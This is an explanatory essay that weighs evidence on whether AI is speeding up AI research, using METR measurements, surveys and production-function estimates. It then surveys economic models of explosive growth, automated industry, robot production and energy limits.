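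In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. It also reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

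At the start of November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, but the announcement therefore adds little to METR's evidence that the pace has already doubled.

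### Tasks with clear answers and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It extends METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

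Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some AI abilities are still improving exponentially but that AI remains weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next also takes judgement, so this weakness could limit how much of AI research AI can take over.

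Consistent with this, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's index may therefore overstate how much faster AI is improving in general.

Benchmarks may also overstate what AI does in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on the work AI completes inside each company. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The length of the real tasks at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that convert benchmark scores directly into months of unsupervised research. It is weaker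 evidence against AI speeding up research, because a researcher who hands over hundreds of short tasks a week can still save a lot of time.

### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. Thomas Kwa recalls in a July note (METR, 2026) that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The result is now dated, because the AI systems were much weaker and the developers had little practice with them. It is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

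Trials of this kind have become hard to run because they need people who will do part of their work without AI, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. Most newer evidence comes from surveys. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers, who said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed overstates value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents, which is one reason to suspect that the answers are too high.

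Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, estimating that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if taken literally, this would mean the company valued AI as much as having employees who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

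These self-reports are weak evidence of how much AI helps, but better evidence that the benefit is growing. People who answer the same question about different dates report a larger benefit for later dates, and outside estimates have also risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite one measure that does not depend on how productive people feel. In Anthropic's own comparison of its staff's research decisions with those of its models, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

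### From lines of code to research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they did before 2025. Coding is only part of research, so research has not necessarily sped up by the same factor. Kwa works out what the increase in code could mean for research.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. In a standard production function, the Cobb–Douglas, research output is then

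research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other. If extra code were nearly worthless without more thinking, sensible researchers would have moved their time to thinking long before their code output rose eightfold. In the extreme case, where research needs code and thinking in fixed proportions, research output could at most double, because coding originally took up only half of the week.

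The calculation assumes that an average line of code is as useful as it was before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 times, which lowers the gain in research to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code of so little value that they would never have written it by hand, and some may write more simply because coding has become more fun. Kwa still considers a gain of about 2.5 times reasonable, but some colleagues at METR think a single measure cannot support so firm a conclusion.

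Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a model that both Kwa and Tadepalli use, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive but have the same chips, progress is only 1.77 times as fast.

Cotra does this kind of calculation in reverse, starting from a doubled pace of capability growth and estimating how much research labour it would take. Larger training runs also contribute to capability, so better algorithms alone could double its growth only by improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to roughly four to nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's estimate is about ten times today's labour. Anthropic employees have informally reported about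 twelve times.

Cotra's estimate of ten times is far above Kwa's estimate for the spring and the figures from METR's survey. Anthropic's internal models may have become much more useful over the summer. A less dramatic explanation, based on Tadepalli's argument, is that more computing power for experiments allowed a smaller gain in labour to produce the same acceleration. The employees' estimate of twelve times is weak support for Cotra's, because people have judged their own gains so badly before.

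### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a number that a company could measure. They rearrange it as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the last term, they compare the index scores of many models with the computing power used to train them. Each doubling of computing power goes with about 4.5 more points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

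The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Making algorithms 1% better adds 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15.4%, those 0.065 points raise it by 1%, which is just enough to make algorithms another 1% better. If each point raises it by less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

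Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the self-reported fourfold uplift arose over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (ln 4 / 16). An average of 15% per point would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

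All of these inputs are uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of initial training. Two later estimates that cover all stages of development are 3.5 times and 10 times a year. At 10 times, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9%. The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. If AI's contribution has recently raised it to sixfold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 25%.

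The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The uplift measures how much more people get done, and their labour is only part of research effort. With the exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 2.1, or just under 5% a point. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing most of the code, so the latest points probably added more than the first ones.

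The 6.5 is the best measured of the three terms, but it treats algorithms and computing power as interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that they are not, because many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. The index also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a step on such a scale, unlike a degree Celsius, need not always represent the same amount of improvement. These differences would cancel out if both estimates came from the same stretch of the scale, but the 6.5 comes from many models and the 9% from the last 16 points.

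Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without self-reports. A company that spends efficiently will spend more on an input the more that input contributes. The middle term then equals AI's share of all research spending multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which describes how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. If that number is 0.3, AI would have to make up about half of research spending to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 the middle term would fall just short even if AI made up all research spending.

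No company publishes that share. OpenAI has said that the fraction of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. This shows that the company values AI researchers much more than it did. But because the fraction cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. It also leaves out salaries. Spending therefore also suggests that the loop is below the threshold and getting stronger, although the multiplier of 0.15 to 0.3 is based on work from 2023.

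### Why a doubled pace could fade

To be self-sustaining, acceleration would have to continue even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, but Anthropic has had a growing supply of both. According to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

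A single improvement in research tools can also double the pace for a while, so one year at double the old pace doesn't rule out a fading feedback loop. Suppose that efficiency had been tripling every year, and that AI makes research twice as productive overnight but then stops improving it. If β, the speed at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 and the number of people and chips is fixed, the growth rate returns to its old level once efficiency has quadrupled, which takes about eleven months. Adding people and chips would make the speedup last longer.

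By Cotra's reasoning, Anthropic could sustain the faster pace only if AI's contribution kept growing, because ideas get harder to find. So the contribution probably grew during the year. But each new model also benefited from larger training runs, and that growth might have been much slower without them. The crucial quantity is how much more a company discovers when only its AI improves.

A company could measure this by randomly assigning comparable research teams its newest model or the previous one, with the same budget for experiments. Dividing the difference in the teams' progress by the difference in the models' index points gives the number to compare with the 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.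 An easier substitute for some of this data would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The data would have to cover several generations of models, because a value above 15% today could fall once a bottleneck appears.

### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a pilot survey on the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. Experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

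METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, from about a year later, suggests that both earlier figures are low. Capability on the index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective computing power, so scores rising 1.9 times as fast suggest that effective computing power is also growing about 1.9 times as fast. But that figure covers only one company, and the figure for all developers' models, 1.4, is much further from three.

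More recent forecasts also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of labour and computing Kwa and Tadepalli use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Such full automation would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

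## When would automated research make growth in the whole economy explode?

Output and research fed each other long before AI. For most of history, people who produced more food could raise more children, and a larger population came up with more ideas for producing food. Roodman (2020) studied this growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In 10,000 BCE, about 4 million people lived at subsistence level and produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices. By 2019, output had reached $73.6 trillion. According to Davidson, the yearly growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

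Roodman explains the acceleration with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. People can now invest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled in each generation.

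### Extrapolating 12,000 years of growth

Roodman fitted an equation with this kind of feedback, plus random shocks, to the historical estimates. It implies that world output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), the technical paper behind the essay, gives the same median. The estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

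Roodman's own tests give reasons to doubt the equation. He fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what would come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than a continuation of it. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts. The oldest output figures are also rough guesses.

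An earlier extrapolation of this type has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, partly as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year by 1968 and then fell by half.

Davidson says this loop ended around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. After that, capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. If this is right, Roodman's equation describes an economy that ended about 140 years ago, and its 2047 date is of little use unless AI systems start doing people's work and restore the loop.

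A reader commenting on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* objects that the world has about four times as many people as in 1880 but has not had four times the growth rate. This is a good argument against theories in which growth is proportional to population. It does not refute theories in which ideas get harder to find, which need a growing number of researchers just to keep growth constant. Those theories also imply that growth will slow as the population stops growing, and Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible.

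He concluded in 2021 that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". In the most thorough survey of economists he could find, the average forecast for growth per person over the century was only 2.1% a year, and all of the economists thought it 90% likely that the figure would be below 5%. But the survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do research.

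### Machines in place of people

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out how automation can close the loop again. Better ideas raise output, some of that output pays for machines, and the machines find more ideas. In one version of their model, machines do a share *a* of the work in production and a share *b* of the work in research. Growth explodes if

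σ/(1 − *a*) × *b*/(1 − φ) > 1

Here σ is the percentage by which 1% more knowledge directly raises output. Dividing it by 1 − *a* adds the effect of the extra machines bought with that output. The second fraction is the percentage by which 1% more machines eventually raises knowledge. Its denominator, 1 − φ, is how fast ideas get harder to find, which is β in the equation for AI research. If the product is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the one before. With σ = 1 and *a*, *b* and φ all equal to one half, the product is 2, so growth explodes even though people still do half of the work.

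The value φ = 0.5 is a generous illustration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of 3.1 for how fast ideas get harder to find across the economy. If machines do all research and 40% of production, roughly capital's share of income today, the product is 1/0.6 × 1/3.1 = 0.54, well below the threshold of 1. Even with research fully automated, machines would have to do about 68% of production before growth exploded.

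Automating production can speed up growth even with no change in research. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to the number of machines, and Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate then rises along with technology. Suppose a machine produces half its own value in a year, people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 1% a year. Output then grows by (0.5 × 20) − 5 + 1 = 6% a year. Once technology has doubled what each machine produces, output grows by 16% a year. Trammell and Korinek review many models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own.

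Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, which the machine example illustrates, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, called a singularity in most of the recent literature, output becomes infinite at a particular date. Automated research can produce a Type II explosion.

They also give reasons why neither may happen. AI may make researchers better at finding ideas, but it would not change how many ideas there are to find. Incentives to innovate could also fail. Suppose every innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. As the machines get faster, each innovation becomes obsolete sooner, so the reward for the human step shrinks. In the extreme case, nobody does the human step and innovation tapers off.

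### Adding up the feedback loops

Aghion and colleagues treat all ideas alike. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separate the research that improves AI software and computer chips from all other research, because progress in those two fields adds directly to the supply of AI workers. Their model has a technological loop, in which AI does research that makes AI better or cheaper to run, and an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if

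f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α) × β_A) > 1

Each *f* is the share of human work that AI has taken over in one part of the economy: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H), and the research that raises productivity everywhere else (A). Each β is the percentage by which research effort must grow to sustain 1% of progress in that field. The βs already allow for duplicated work, so 1/β_S corresponds to *r* in the software-only models. α is capital's share of income, and 1 − α is labour's share, about 0.6.

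The formula gives the effect of a 1% rise in AI labour, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. If AI does 20% of the work in all four parts of the economy, 1% more AI labour is like having 0.2% more workers.

- In production, output eventually rises by 0.2%, which pays for 0.2% more chips.
- In software research, β_S is about 1, so software becomes 0.2% more efficient.
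- In hardware research, β_H is 0.2, so chips become 1% better.
- In other research, β_A is 3.1, so productivity rises by 0.065%. Higher productivity also leads firms to invest more in ordinary capital, and output ends up 0.11% higher. That pays for 0.11% more chips.

The total is 1.51%. The first 1% of extra AI labour has led to another 1.51%, which leads to even more, and growth explodes.

The same weights give the threshold for any combination of sectors.

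| Where AI takes over the same share of work | Sum if that share is *f* | Share at which the sum reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) × *f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | (1 + 5) × *f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × *f* | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × *f* | 100% |

Automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold for explosive growth. But it would greatly reduce the amount of automation required in other sectors. If AI did half of the software research, automating 8% of the work everywhere else would be enough.

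Growth can also speed up a lot without exploding. If AI does 8% of the work everywhere, the sum is 0.60. An extra 1% of AI labour then leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If AI does 12%, the total is about 10%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, that 8% automation is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. An economy just below the threshold for explosive growth could therefore look much like one just above it for some time.

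### Why 13% is so low

People have automated far more than 13% of their work since the industrial revolution, but growth did not explode, partly because earlier machines did not do research on better machines. The low threshold also depends on how the model combines the work of people and AI. It uses the Cobb–Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so AI's tasks keep the same share of total costs however cheap they become.

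Aghion and colleagues think this form fits history poorly. It implies that automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. They prefer an elasticity below 1, which makes the remaining human tasks bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, and show that AI can still overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13% threshold therefore applies to an economy without bottlenecks, and isn't comparable to a survey of how many tasks AI can do today.

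The inputs matter too. The next table halves and doubles each β while leaving the others as they were.

| Change | Threshold if AI takes over the same share everywhere | Threshold for software and hardware research only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% |
| β_S = 0.5 | 12% | 14% |
| β_S = 2 | 14% | 18% |
| β_H = 0.1 | 8% | 9% |
| β_H = 0.4 | 20% | 29% |
| β_A = 1.55 | 12% | 17% |
| β_A = 6.2 | 14% | 17% |

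Hardware research dominates because its weight is 5 out of a total of 7.54, five times the weight of production and about nine times that of other research. The column puts the effect of automating a task in hardware research at about ten times that of automating one in production, but the formula gives five. Without any automation of hardware research, AI would have to take over 39% of the work in the other three parts of the economy for growth to explode.

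The value of 0.2 comes from the history of computer chips. It means that research effort growing by 7% a year can sustain an improvement of 35% a year. This may not continue. Roodman notes that each further improvement in chips is becoming more expensive, and some of the gains came from making transistors smaller, which cannot go on forever. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with β_H = 1, the threshold would be well above 13%, at 28% everywhere or 50% of software and hardware research.

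The claim that automating software research could make growth explode by itself depends most on the software estimate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9, correspond to a β_S between 0.53 and 0.83, which means that between 53% and 83% of software research would have to be automated. If β_S is above 1, even full automation of software research would not be enough without help from other sectors. The available data cannot settle whether β_S is above or below 1.

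Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition that includes training data and the computing power used for training and experiments. Using it requires estimates of five more elasticities, among them the effect of AI capability on economic output, so it is harder to turn into a single threshold.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how quickly growth could explode. AI does all of the software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and the output of the model becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this case is

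1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

Software research contributes most of the sum, so the result depends on different evidence than the 13% threshold does. Doubling β_H to 0.4 lowers the sum only to 1.20. Raising β_S from 1 to 1.5 lowers it to 0.99, and growth no longer explodes.

Growth explodes so quickly in the simulation because it is calibrated to recent trends in AI, where computing power and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. When these gains feed back into output, the loop is very fast from the start. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and leave out bottlenecks. They also assume the automated shares, so the six years begin when AI reaches those shares, not today. Nobody yet knows when AI will do all of software research, and 5% of the work in every other sector is a modest share only if firms can put AI to use there.

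### From the threshold to a date

Crossing the line does not determine when anything dramatic happens. In the simplest equation for explosive growth, the growth rate of a quantity is proportional to that quantity raised to a power ε, and the time until it becomes infinite is

1/(ε × initial growth rate)

ε measures how far the feedback exceeds what is needed for steady growth. If ε is 0.1 and the quantity starts out growing at 3% a year, as the world economy roughly does, infinity is 333 years away. If ε is 0.5, it is 67 years away. But AI software whose efficiency doubles every 4.5 months would get there in about five years with an ε of only 0.1. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that output could take many decades to explode if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

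Luck in research makes the date even less predictable. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth progress in AI software with separate discoveries that arrive at random, but more often as the software improves. Using Chan and colleagues' estimates, and assuming that each discovery doubles the quality of the software, its formulas give an average of 19 months until the explosion, with a standard deviation of 7 months. The standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the average time left, so it is still about three weeks when that average has fallen to two months. Smaller, more frequent discoveries would make the date easier to predict. Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

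Their most useful result for the whole economy concerns a loop that may be barely above the threshold. If ε is certainly positive but could be arbitrarily close to zero, then after a long wait, the chance that the explosion still hasn't happened only halves each time the wait doubles. The average waiting time is therefore infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen eventually. Evidence that the sum in Davidson and colleagues' formula is above 1 would thus be of little use for forecasting the next twenty years unless it also showed by how much.

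### What infinite output can mean

Trammell and Korinek write that basic physics rules out infinite output, and that even steady exponential growth cannot last forever. But growth could follow the explosive path for a while, until land, energy or something else that has rarely held back growth in recent times becomes scarce. Ord compares this to exponential growth, which often describes the start of an S-shaped curve well. An explosive curve could likewise be accurate for only a few years and still cover a very large rise in capability.

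How much richer people became would therefore depend on where the limits are, which can't be inferred from the explosion condition. Aghion and colleagues give power plants as an example of a technology near its physical limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for more. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in his simulation still took off, but the boom drained the resources and output then collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people can change what they use, but the simulation shows that the same feedback can produce a crash.

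Delays also prevent infinite growth in finite time, as retraining time does in Ord's model. In Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, however short, is enough. Delays are longer in the wider economy than in software, because extra output has to be turned into chip factories, power plants and machines before it can add to the supply of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues list the physical constraints on building computing power among the factors that will determine how fast the economic loop can run.

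## How fast could machines build more machines?

A company that doubles its machines today soon runs short of people to operate them. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the last, and lasting growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. If AI and robots could do all the work, the company could add labor by buying more of them. Trammell and Korinek show that growth can then continue without new ideas.

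How fast it grows depends on how much people invest and how much capital production requires:

growth = investment share ÷ (capital ÷ yearly output) − depreciation

Suppose an economy has $300 billion of capital and produces $100 billion a year, so its capital is worth three years of output. If people invest 25% of output, they add $25 billion, or 8.3% of the capital. If depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, is 5%, capital grows by 3.3%, and so does output.

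| Share of output invested | Capital worth 3 years of output | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 15% | 24% | 35% |
| 50% | 12% | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 100% | 28% | 45% | 66% | 95% |

Full automation alone is therefore not enough for very fast growth. If capital were worth three years of output, growth would stay below 30% a year even if people invested everything they produced. Growth could reach 30% if, for example, people invested half of output and capital were worth only 1.4 years of output.

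Factories could produce more with the same capital by running day and night. If every machine and building produced for twice as many hours, what now takes three years to produce would take a year and a half. But much of today's capital is housing and offices, which would not produce more this way, so investment would also have to shift towards machinery. Robots would have to be cheap relative to the value of their work, and reliable enough to keep the plants running.

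Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach 30% growth with an investment share of only 20%. They assume that a digital worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they take to be 10^15 operations per second. That much computing cost about $15,000 in 2023. If we ignore depreciation, as they do, the formula implies that all the capital in their economy, including chips, is worth only eight months of output. It is so low because cheap workers can make up for scarce machines in their model. This substitution is harder in real factories, where extra workers get little more steel out of a furnace that is already full. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. If a digital worker needs ten times as much computing, growth above 30% looks unlikely at 2023 computing prices, though Erdil and Besiroglu expected those prices to halve about every two and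 a half years.

### Doubling times from industrial data

Another approach starts from what each industry physically needs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, steelmaking requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel and electronics, and a new steel mill requires machinery and concrete. Binder adds data on each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out. He calculates the fastest that all the industries could expand together if machines did the work and production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

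*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series on this calculation, adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into the number of years output takes to double. Each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

| Added to the calculation | Current operating hours | Wartime-style operation | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
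| Cost of robots and AI computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last row corresponds to growth of about 26%, 38% and 77% a year. According to the series, other estimates that assume full automation are similar, including one from Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 work for Forethought on an "industrial explosion". Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years.

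Some bacteria can double in less than an hour, which shows that much faster copying is physically possible. But they grow from ready-made nutrients and do not have to build power stations or chip factories, so they are a better guide to what some future technology might achieve than to how fast today's industries could expand.

Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. The technical series shows a larger effect, with the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current operating hours, before any of the other complications are included. Doubling every 2.1 years is still very fast, but the cost of replacing workers clearly affects the growth rate.

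In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Binder does not convert this growth into GDP because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. Consumption could also grow much more slowly than the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can copy themselves but consumer goods still require people. If 1% more machines raises the output of consumer goods by a third of a percent, the number of machines could double every year while consumption grew by 26%.

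People could become much richer just by having more of the goods that already exist. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that, with enough resources, everyone could live as well as a country's richest residents without any new technology. Binder estimates that bringing the whole world to a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output.

### Starting from today's economy

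The doubling times in the table apply to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. Today's economy produces too few machines to expand that quickly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route from today's economy to the heavily industrial one without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the key industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital. If people invest up to half of output and new capital takes half a year to become productive, utilities double in 4.3 years and quadruple in 6.6. With an investment share of 30% and a delay of one year, doubling takes 6.7 years and quadrupling takes more than ten.

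These years are counted from when machines can do all the work. If that happened in 2040, energy output in the faster case would reach roughly twice today's level in 2044 and four times in early 2047. The calculation also assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly from the first day, whereas real investors might need time to see the opportunity. But an economy close to full automation would probably have built many robots and factories already, which would shorten the transition.

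### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. But the total grew by only 9%, a rate that would double it in eight years. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, an increase of only 23% over three years. Plan A would limit the United States to 80 million robots in 2032, 16 times as many as factories worldwide had in 2025.

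Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Over 16,000 more followed in the third quarter, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Infox.ru, 2026). These counts are uncertain, because *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry body that puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half. Liao describes manufacturers using the robots on trial factory lines, so shipments are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do.

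Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand suddenly surges. In the third quarter, the industry shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year, so production would have to double every six or seven months to reach that range. It has recently grown that fast, but Epoch AI found that production of established types of robot took 10 to 16 months to double. At that rate, the industry would make only about 0.5 to 1.5 million humanoids a year by mid-2030.

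The price of humanoid robots is a smaller obstacle than their ability. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, did the job as well as a person, and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. A $100,000 robot working at half a person's speed would take about nine months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that current humanoids may lack the dexterity and intelligence for such work, but Binder expects that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. If he is wrong, cheap robot bodies will not produce these growth rates.

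### Energy

Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover roughly another 1.5 trillion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel used for everything else in the meantime. Increasing capital fivefold would take at least 2.5 trillion. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

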